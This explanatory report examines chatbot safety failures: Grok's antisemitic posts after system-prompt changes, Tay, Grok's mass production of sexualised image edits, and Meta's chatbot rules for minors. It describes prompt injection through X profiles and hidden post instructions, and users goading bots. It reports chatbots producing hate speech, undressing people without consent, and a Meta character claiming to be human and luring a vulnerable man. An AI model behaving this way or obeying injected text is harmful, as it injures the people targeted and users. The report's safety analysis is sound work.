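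French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 Le Monde report that Vergnolle links to. In May the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation and asked judges to place Musk, X Corp. and xAI under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had not appeared for questioning in April. In July 2025, before the deepfake controversy, X denied wrongdoing and called the French inquiry politically motivated. At that time the inquiry concerned X's algorithm and data.

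The suspicion about X's value is harder to prove than the claim that xAI neglected safety, because it requires evidence of what Musk intended. A tiny safety team, unheeded warnings and a jump in downloads would be equally consistent with a plan to profit from outrage and with a rush to catch up with OpenAI that nobody with authority wanted to slow down.

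## Why have chatbots posted hate speech in public?

Microsoft's chatbot Tay praised Hitler in 2016, and xAI's Grok did so in 2025 on the same social network. Both bots were imitating strangers' posts. A loose policy can explain why a chatbot swears or insults people on request, but not why these two praised Hitler, which neither company wanted.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* (2016), Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within hours Tay repeated users' racist remarks and then wrote its own, as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

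Microsoft had built filters and run stress tests before it launched Tay. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company apologised for a "critical oversight" that had let a coordinated group exploit a vulnerability, but did not say what the vulnerability was. It said the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which is a different goal from finding out what a hostile crowd could make Tay write.

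### "White genocide", May 2025

Tay was supposed to learn from its users. Grok's model stays the same between updates, but each answer also depends on the system prompt and the thread, which can override what the model learned in training. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the @grok account's system prompt. The bot began bringing up "white genocide", a false claim about South Africa, in replies to people who had asked about something else.

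xAI's explanation, which the blogger Gruber (2025) reproduces, was that an "unauthorized modification" had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Gruber points out that the company never said who made it. There had been a similar case in February, when Grok's prompt briefly told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, xAI blamed that one on an employee who had come from OpenAI.

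xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made the May change got around it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists what the company promised next:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without a review.
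- A team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

### Sixteen hours in July

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. That Sunday, xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that users were soon complaining that Grok had tilted to the right.

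At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI released a separate update to some of the software that prepares @grok's input. The update accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed in place for 16 hours.

xAI later experimented with Grok's instructions to find the ones responsible and blamed three, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI said these lines made Grok put an engaging answer ahead of its values and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

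NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes the results. When asked about a woman in a screenshot from a video, Grok pointed to an X account with the surname Steinberg, accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added an antisemitic remark about the name. The video seems to have been at least four years older than the floods, and the account appears to have been unconnected to the woman. When asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jews, Grok named Hitler. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video-game character. Neo-Nazi accounts joined in and goaded it into recommending another Holocaust.

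### Was the model to blame?

xAI's apology said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the words that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. On the same day, 12 July, Musk posted that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative (2025) reproduces the post. A foundation model is the large trained model underneath a chatbot, so Musk was blaming the thing his company had just cleared.

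Some good evidence supports xAI's account. The timing fits, and xAI says it traced the behaviour to particular lines by experiment. Reports collected in *No, Grok, No*, by the AI blogger Zvi, also suggest that the private version of Grok behaved normally that week. If the model alone had been the problem, private users should have seen the same behaviour.

However, none of the three lines mentions Jews or Nazis. Zvi did not believe that Sunday's "politically incorrect" line alone could have caused the posts, and was very confident that it would not have had a similar effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Zvi had not tested this informed guess, and made it before xAI revealed the restored instructions. Read also thought a prompt edit was generally too weak to change a chatbot's personality so completely, and suspected that new training data had contributed. The computer scientist Talia Ringer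 told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that @grok was probably already running Grok 4, which xAI released that Wednesday. If Ringer was right, the private and public versions may have used different models, so comparing them proves much less.

Critics also pointed to antisemitic replies that nobody had asked for. The clearest example is the remark about the name Steinberg, because the user had only wanted to know who was in a picture. The replies about Hollywood are more ambiguous. Grok posted unprompted complaints about "anti-white stereotypes" in films, but it named Jewish executives only after a user asked whether a particular group ran the industry. Zvi places this exchange before the worst of the episode. If it took place before Monday night, the restored instructions can't have caused it. Screenshots are imperfect evidence, though, because a post can contain instructions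 to Grok that readers don't see.

xAI was probably right about the trigger and wrong to clear the model. An instruction to be blunt and match the tone of a thread might make any chatbot unpleasant. A chatbot with firm trained limits would still have stopped well short of recommending Hitler. Musk said as much on 9 July when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a habit of the model. Deleting the three lines ended the episode but did nothing about that habit.

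### Did anything check the replies?

On the evening of 8 July, the Grok account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", the German broadcaster DW reported. Evidently xAI had no effective check in place before then. It is unclear from the statement whether the ban was an output filter, another line in the system prompt or something else.

Even a crude filter should have caught the worst replies. A word list could have held back every reply containing "Hitler" until a guard model had checked it, delaying answers about the Second World War by only a few seconds. The Steinberg remark is harder to catch because it contains no slur. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, PolyGuard caught nearly all such veiled hate in English, but it also flagged most of the harmless text that resembled it.

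Giving the filter more context should reduce those false alarms. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) used language models to label posts from Facebook and Telegram. The models made fewer mistakes about users criticising antisemitism and newspapers reporting on it when they were given the source of each post. A general-purpose model can also fail to give a verdict. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025), the smaller Llama model refused to label posts more often than any other model tested, and Gemma models gave the most ambiguous answers. Prompts that guided the models' reasoning cut Llama's refusals to almost zero. A platform using such a model as a filter would still need a rule for replies that get no verdict, and the safe rule is to hold them.

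xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. The Grok account said it was removing them after complaints from X users and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, according to Ynetnews' *Musk chatbot Grok removes antisemitic posts after backlash*. X deleted some of them several hours after they appeared, as AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports. By that afternoon @grok had stopped posting text, but it went on posting images for a while. xAI's statement gives no count of the offensive replies.

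### Would the promises made in May have prevented July?

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders notice Sunday's change but didn't prevent it, and xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line only on Tuesday, when the scandal was already under way. Publication helped even less with the restored instructions. Those came in through the surrounding software, so the published prompt may have differed from the text Grok received.

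The promised review had a similar gap, because it was supposed to stop employees from editing a prompt without approval, and Monday's change was a software update that altered the prompt as a side effect. xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the update. A reviewer who looked only at the new code might easily have missed the few old sentences it restored to the prompt.

The May promises, as xAI worded them, would probably not have prevented the failure, but the round-the-clock team should have made it much shorter. The update went live late at night, xAI noticed the problem in the morning, and the bot kept running until the afternoon. Either the team wasn't working yet, or it lacked the tools or the authority to switch @grok off.

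xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the shutdown. It came without a system card, the safety report that leading AI companies usually publish with a new model, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Such tests say little about hate speech. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the viral posts about MechaHitler. Willison (2025) records the repair, which was yet another addition to the system prompt, telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

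### Later incidents

In November 2025, Grok replied in French under a post about a neo-Nazi and claimed that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the reply appeared on a Monday and was still up on Wednesday evening, after a million views. Grok later posted a correction. The reply used technical language about ventilation and contained no insults, so a filter for abusive wording could easily have missed it. Leaving it up for two days is harder to excuse, because very few of Grok's replies get close to a million views, and any system that sent the most-viewed replies to a person for review would have found it quickly.

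In March 2026, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments. Grok falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 fans died, and wrote racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. An X executive told British MPs that some responses were unacceptable and that engineers were investigating (Carroll, 2026, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*). Digit reported that Grok told users the Liverpool posts were not hate speech under UK law because the law doesn't protect football fans as a group, but that argument wouldn't cover the posts about religion.

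The March posts had a different cause from the July ones. Users asked Grok for abuse and got it without needing a jailbreak. xAI's published refusal policy may not cover hate speech. It is unclear what the July "ban" consisted of, but it either didn't cover abuse on request or didn't work.

In August 2026, users put provocative statements in their own X profiles and Grok repeated them, including a call to kill Musk, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). This was prompt injection, and it exploited much the same weakness as in July 2025, when the bot also went along with strangers' text.

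Grok's public replies vary in the views they express. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Grok criticised Musk for friendly exchanges with a Nazi on X. A single reply, hateful or not, can't show what the bot usually writes or whether it has become safer.

The threads remain a problem for any bot that matches their tone. *Nearly three-quarters of daily X posts mentioning Jews were antisemitic* (Ben-David, 2026) reports that the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, examined X posts containing the word "Jew" over 12 hours and judged nearly three-quarters of them antisemitic. The sample is short, the judgement is the group's own, and people hostile to Jews may use that word more than others do. But even if the true share were half as large, a bot told to reflect the tone of those threads would often write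 something antisemitic.

### Tests of chatbots for antisemitism

The ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) summarises its AI Index, the largest published test. Between August and October 2025, researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models, using survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret. Human and AI evaluators then judged whether each model recognised and rebutted antisemitic or extremist ideas.

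Anthropic's Claude scored 80 out of 100, the highest of the six models. Grok came last with 21 and did particularly poorly in long conversations and with images and documents, according to Tom's Guide. All six had weaknesses. On average, they did best on survey questions and worst on summaries, where some supplied arguments for a hateful theory without indicating that it was false. They handled old tropes about Jews and the media better than extremist material.

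A model loses points on the ADL's index for failing to challenge a bad idea, which is a much milder fault than inventing one, so Grok's score of 21 doesn't mean that it wrote hate speech in 79% of chats. The index also covers hostility to Zionism, and people disagree about when that is antisemitic. The ADL designed the chats to resemble ordinary use, so they don't show how well a model would resist pressure from a crowd of neo-Nazis. The test also covered the model rather than the @grok account, which has its own prompts and threads.

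The index also can't show whether training or filters made the difference. Morgan Clark, an assistant research director at the ADL's Center for Technology and Society, says in Jewish Louisville's *You can’t always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism* that the research doesn't explain why some models did better. In a later ADL test, every chatbot was worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*. Filters are also weaker in languages other than English, so adding one might not help Persian speakers much.

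### Changing a live chatbot safely

A review of prompt changes should cover the complete text that reaches the model, including everything that software adds. The operator can store an approved copy and have the system raise an alarm, or refuse to run, when the live text differs. This check would have caught the edit in May and the restored instructions in July, as long as no single person could change the approved copy.

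Grok's July instructions look fairly harmless on paper, so someone has to run a prompt to see its effects. The New York Times showed how easy this is by running Grok's old system prompts through xAI's developer service and asking 41 political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that instructions such as the "politically incorrect" one moved the answers to the right. An operator could run the same kind of comparison before a change goes live, using hostile threads as well as polite questions. xAI says it replayed the threads that had triggered Grok's July posts, but only after the posts had caused harm.

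A staged release limits the harm from whatever the tests miss. The operator first applies a change to a small share of replies, then extends it to more if nothing goes wrong. In the busy week that Mei and colleagues counted, Grok posted roughly 26,000 replies an hour, or about 420,000 in 16 hours. A change applied to 1% of replies would have affected about 4,200 in that time.

A small trial can, however, miss a rare failure. Suppose, for illustration, that one reply in a thousand is hateful. At 1% of traffic, the first hateful reply would take about four hours to appear on average, and a filter or a person would still have to spot it. An operator who widened the release after an hour would usually have seen nothing wrong. Replaying hostile threads finds such failures much faster, so a staged release works best as a second safeguard.

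An emergency shutdown needs someone on duty at all hours who can use it without waiting for an executive. It should stop both text and images, and cause little enough disruption that staff don't hesitate to use it. If the fault is new, returning to the previous day's prompt and software is often better than silencing the chatbot. In July, going back one day would have removed the restored instructions but left Sunday's changes in place.

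A company also has to keep a chatbot offline after shutting it down. On 30 March 2016, five days after its apology, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, and the bot posted about drugs before the company shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

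## How did Grok come to make millions of sexualised images?

Grok's image scandal in the winter of 2025–26 followed a feature launch that X had planned, unlike its antisemitic posts in July 2025, which followed an accidental software update. In late December, Elon Musk announced that X users could, with one click, have Grok edit pictures posted on the platform. Use of the feature rose sharply on 29 December, according to *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. Users soon began asking Grok to undress the people in the pictures, mostly women and sometimes children.

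xAI had about seven months' notice of the problem. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind such images, cites a 404 Media article from May 2025 about Grok undressing women publicly on X.

The new feature made the abuse much easier. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making and posting a fake intimate image used to take four steps: finding a capable tool, getting a photograph of the victim, making the image in private and posting it. On X, the tool and often the photograph were already in the thread, and Grok published the image in its reply.

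On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported in The New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The researcher Genevieve Oh monitored the @grok account for 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

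### Two rounds of restrictions

X first limited image-making through the @grok account to paying users, on 9 January according to CCDH or 8 January according to the Times. The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism's timeline notes that Grok would still undress people for anyone who paid, and that the web version remained free. Editorji's *X implements tech measures to prevent Grok from generating sexualised AI content* reports that X argued the limit would help it hold abusers accountable.

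On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users, DW reported. X also stopped users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures are illegal. Gizmodo called the announcement confusing because the rules for tagging @grok differed from those for Grok's own tab on X.

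| Restriction | What it changed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Image-making for paying users only, about 9 January | Who may call the tool | Anything a paying user asked for |
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing, 14 January | A content check on the @grok account, of a kind X did not name | Grok's tab on X, the Grok app and the website |
| No bikini or underwear pictures of real people where illegal, 14 January | Content rules that depend on the user's location | Users everywhere else |

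X did not say whether the editing block was an input filter, an output filter or a new instruction to the model. It seems to have been narrow, because Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in one-piece bathing suits. A rule against particular garments would have that effect, but a check for sexualised edits should have caught both.

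The Grok app and website continued to make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app was still undressing real people after the block. The most serious material may have come from outside the public account. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, which classifies child abuse images in the UK, said on 8 January it had found clearly illegal images of girls on the dark web, allegedly made with Grok. It had found none from Grok on X.

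### How many images were there?

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. To find sexualised images of children, researchers used an AI-assisted search and then checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18. They found 101 in the sample, which implies about 23,000 in total.

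The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on so few images. The chance variation in a small count is roughly its square root, and a 95% range extends about two of those on either side:

101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 81 to 121

Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X, so the total number of sexualised images of children is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The same kind of calculation gives a margin of only about 30,000 either way for all sexualised images.

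Mistakes by the AI tool could matter much more for the larger figure. CCDH reports an F1 score of 95% for it. This score combines the share of flagged images that really were sexualised (P) with the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a tool with this score made only false alarms, the true total would be about 2.7 million. If it made only misses, the total would be about 3.3 million. Equal numbers of false alarms and misses would cancel out, and the total would match the estimate of 3 million.

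The definition of "sexualised" covers any photorealistic person in swimwear or underwear, including people who do not exist. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not say how many of the people had consented or how many of the original photographs were already revealing. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of non-consensual intimate images.

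The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. Its reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to classify images as sexual or not. They checked a selection of the images by hand before making the estimate.

The dates explain little of the 1.2 million gap, since Grok posted only about 200,000 images in the two extra days that CCDH covered. The counts differ mainly in who and what they included. In an earlier sample of 20,000 Grok images, 81% of the people in minimal clothing presented as women, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). If that share also held for CCDH's 3 million images, about 2.4 million would show women. CCDH's broad definition and the Times' deliberately cautious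 method could easily account for the remaining 600,000 of the gap.

AI Forensics also reported that 2% of all the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times the share CCDH reported for children. The two figures are compatible because AI Forensics included 18-year-olds and images that were not sexual. It also used Google's Gemini model to judge age. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) gives the sample's dates as 25 December to 1 January, so most of the sample predates the peak.

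For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite MrDeepFakes, once one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people. At its peak in 2023 it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Most of those videos were probably far more explicit than a bikini picture, so the comparison is only about volume.

### Why Grok's text safeguards did not protect people in photographs

Six weeks before the feature became popular, xAI published a safety report, dated 17 November 2025, on its new model, Grok 4.1. The report listed CSAM among the requests that xAI's input filters reject. It gave error rates only for the biology and chemistry filters, so it didn't show how well xAI blocked requests for CSAM. Its examples of filtered requests did not include sexual images of adults.

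xAI also tested whether the model itself refused harmful requests. It used several thousand written requests in six languages, and Grok answered 5% or 7% of them, depending on the version. None of the reported tests asked Grok to make or edit an image. The report described a model available in xAI's own apps and did not mention the @grok account.

Even a perfect score on those tests would not have shown that the image tool was safe. The same request to change someone's outfit can be harmless when the picture is from a clothing catalogue and abusive when it shows a classmate, so a language model trained to refuse harmful text has to connect the request with the photograph. Even if it does, the separate image generator that receives the request may produce something more revealing than the user asked for. If an editing button sends requests straight to the generator, the language model cannot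 refuse them.

Fontana and colleagues found many such requests in a later sample of 1,526 public conversations in which Grok had sexualised somebody when asked. In 28.4% of them, the user asked for a particular costume, typically supplying one picture of the person and another of the outfit. Three quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of change. A filter that checked only the latest message might classify each change as innocent.

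A safe image tool therefore needs its own checks, starting with the uploaded photograph. The operator can match uploads against hash lists and use an age classifier to block edits to clothing or pose if the person might be a child. It can also forbid users to edit a stranger's picture.

Developers can also build limits into the image generator. Fontana and colleagues mention SafeGen, a 2024 method that removes a generator's internal representations of explicit content so it cannot easily draw nudity. This is the image equivalent of a trained limit. SafeGen would not help much against suggestive poses or swimwear, which a generator must also be able to draw for ordinary pictures.

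Software can make a last check before publication by comparing the original photograph, the request and the finished image. Fontana and colleagues recommend such a check. In their own study, they gave all three to Qwen3.5, an open model that can read pictures, for 50,041 conversations. It flagged 2,643, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of those. As a filter, it would have wrongly blocked 1,117 conversations, or about 2.3% of the harmless ones. That is a high rate for ordinary text replies, but a blocked edit does a user very little harm compared with what a published fake can do to its victim.

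Oregon's lawsuit of November 2026 alleges that Grok lacked several checks that the state calls industry standard. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, lists them:

- adequate red-teaming before release, in which testers try to make a product misbehave;
- adequate filtering of prompts and outputs;
- evaluation by independent outsiders;
- effective monitoring of the methods people use to get around the safeguards.

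No court has ruled on the allegations. The claim about output filtering is the easiest to believe, because the Times used AI models and some manual checking to find hundreds of thousands of sexualised images, and X could have run similar models before Grok posted the images. But the counts do not prove that X had no filter, since a filter tuned to catch only full nudity might have let most of them through.

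### Retests after 14 January

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok privately with clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and told it that the people pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to their report in the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had also warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests on 27 and 28 January. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance, and X did not say whether it had changed anything.

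Unlike the costume requests, these requests were worded in a way that showed the lack of consent, so a chatbot could have recognised it without examining the photograph. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests, usually with a warning. Grok called a request inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave no answer, showed an error message or produced a picture of somebody else, so outsiders could not tell which safeguard had worked.

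The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. They also found that the @grok account was no longer posting sexualised images in such large numbers, so the January restrictions had made some difference in public. xAI repeatedly answered their questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

The Verge had similar results with pictures of men. Its reporter uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok removed his clothes in them for free in the app, in its chat interface on X and on the website. The website didn't require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. X's block had covered the @grok account, but anyone could avoid it by using one of these other interfaces.

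There was abuse on the public account too. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after both rounds of restrictions. They confirmed 1,526 cases, or 3.05% of the image conversations they could analyse. In 57 of these cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding these cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

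The true share may be somewhat higher. In a check of 100 conversations that Qwen3.5 had not flagged, the reported accuracy implies that it missed one case. The same miss rate across all of the more than 47,000 unflagged conversations would add several hundred cases to the total, but a sample of 100 is too small to estimate the number reliably.

CCDH's 65% covers every photorealistic person in revealing clothing, while this 3% covers only explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the restrictions removed nearly all the abuse. Fontana and colleagues had no comparable data from before January, so they could not say whether the share had fallen.

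Only 5.2% of their cases involved putting someone in swimwear, which X had named in its announcement. Far more, 60.4%, involved making the person's existing clothes more revealing. Users may have moved to requests that the block did not cover, although this too is uncertain without earlier data.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active were responsible for 20.3% of the cases. By then the Grok account made images only for paying subscribers, so X should have had a good idea who these users were. Suspending users after a few confirmed cases would have stopped a good deal of this abuse without better image analysis.

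About 81% of the targets presented as women. Celebrities were not the main targets, and the model classified nearly a quarter of the people as private individuals. That figure is rough, because the model identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time.

### Images that stayed online

On 15 January, 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Each had been public for at least a week, because the sample ended on 8 January. X could have searched for the rest, since a small non-profit was able to find these in a sample.

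Reporting an image is a poor substitute for such a search. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported non-consensual nude images to X. X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed images the researchers had reported for copyright infringement.

Some images stayed on xAI's own website. In June 2026, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported that, of hundreds of public links to images and videos on Grok.com, dozens led to sexualised material, some of it made without the subject's consent. The pages did not show when users had made the images, so WIRED's review is better evidence of poor clean-up than of a continuing failure to block new images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) notes that xAI had pledged months earlier to improve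 its safeguards. An operator that improves its output filter can run it again on everything it already stores, which would probably have found these images.

In September 2026, two investigations looked at child abuse material on X. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents them as showing that Grok was still generating banned images. But according to PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified 65 cases in which Grok had made sexualised or exploitative images of children, all from before X tightened its restrictions. Some showed known abuse victims, whose ordinary clothed photographs users had asked Grok to alter. Hash matching would be unlikely to stop that, because hash lists cover abuse images and not a victim's other photographs.

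The New York Times found more than 75 previously flagged abuse images on X between January and June. Some had stayed up long enough to get hundreds of views. Hash matching is meant to stop known images, so this failure had little to do with Grok. X replied that it had acted against 780,000 accounts in the previous month and sent 1.3 million images to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that year, leading to 543 arrests. Those numbers suggest a large enforcement effort, but they don't show what share of the material X misses.

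Oregon's complaint says that X Corp. and xAI together sent 116,850 reports to the centre's CyberTipline in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. The state treats the rise as evidence of weak safeguards, although better detection would also produce more reports. More damaging is its claim that xAI alone had sent more than 135,000 reports since 2025, of which fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) attributes the same criticism to the centre itself.

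xAI has mostly blamed users. In July it filed a lawsuit against a user that was the first of its kind (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*), while it was itself facing suits that blamed the company. In September an abuse survivor sued over images that Grok had allegedly made from photographs of her (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*).

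After the Oregon and Virginia lawsuits in November, the company again accused abusers of deliberately getting around its safeguards. It also said that classifiers now "screen every prompt before an image is generated and check every output after". Critics had asked for both filters on every image, but in its statement the company did not say when it introduced them or how often they fail. It promised to refuse "explicit" images of minors and real people. Many of the images from January showed people in swimwear, and a filter for explicit images only might still let those through.

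## What happens in private chats with children and vulnerable people?

Outsiders could count Grok's sexualised images because Grok posted them in public. In a private chat, nobody else sees the replies, and a lonely teenager who thinks of a chatbot as a friend is unlikely to report it. Most evidence about private chats therefore comes from leaked documents, lawsuits, surveys and tests in which adults pose as children.

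### Harm that builds over many messages

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot character that her friends ignore her, and it sympathises. A week later it tells her that it understands her better than they do. Then it says it misses her when she is away, and later it agrees that there is no point in talking to her parents. A filter that scores one message at a time could pass all of these, because people often write such things to each other. You can see that the child is being cut off from people who could help her only by reading the whole conversation.

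Trained limits can also weaken as a chat goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges. The model might suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that violates those safeguards many messages later.

OpenAI published this on the day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. They allege that its moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both figures are right, the main problem was the lack of a rule for responding to repeated flags, not a failure to detect individual messages.

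A chatbot that remembers earlier chats can return to a harmful topic in later ones. In the summer of 2025, Common Sense Media tested Meta AI with accounts registered to teenagers. The Washington Post reported that in one test the bot went along with a plan for a joint suicide, then brought it up in later conversations.

### What Meta's written rules allowed

On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

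These standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's attractiveness. One approved example was an admiring reply to a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but that limit, as Reuters quoted it, covered only children below Meta's minimum age for an account.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which he said prohibit sexualising children. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Given who had approved the document, it is hard to believe that the passages were an unnoticed mistake. However, the standards defined the limit of acceptable behaviour rather than the ideal, so they did not instruct chatbots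 to flirt with children.

Training or filtering a chatbot to this policy, however accurately, would not have protected children from romantic replies, because the policy allowed them. A contractor who followed the standards would have marked such a reply as acceptable, and a guard model built on them would have let it through.

Meta had earlier tried to show that the problem was small. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with testers posing as minors. Meta replied that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to under-18s over 30 days. That sounds tiny, but a keen user receives a lot of responses. If the sexual ones were spread at random, a teenager who received 1,000 responses would have this chance of seeing at least one:

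1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

In reality they probably cluster in a few users' role-play chats, so fewer teenagers see any, but those who do see many more.

Adults can be vulnerable too. Reuters also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. A Meta character called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him on Messenger, repeatedly told him she was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to meet her and died three days later. Safeguards for teenagers would not have helped him, but a rule that no character may claim to be human or invite users to meet would have covered him without Meta having to know his age or health.

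### What Meta changed

*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta first promised to make its chatbots avoid sexual conversations with minors. In October 2025, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described a wider set of limits in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*. Teenagers could talk only to a limited group of AI characters, about subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. Meta also aimed to avoid replies that would seem out of place in a film rated suitable for ages 13 and up.

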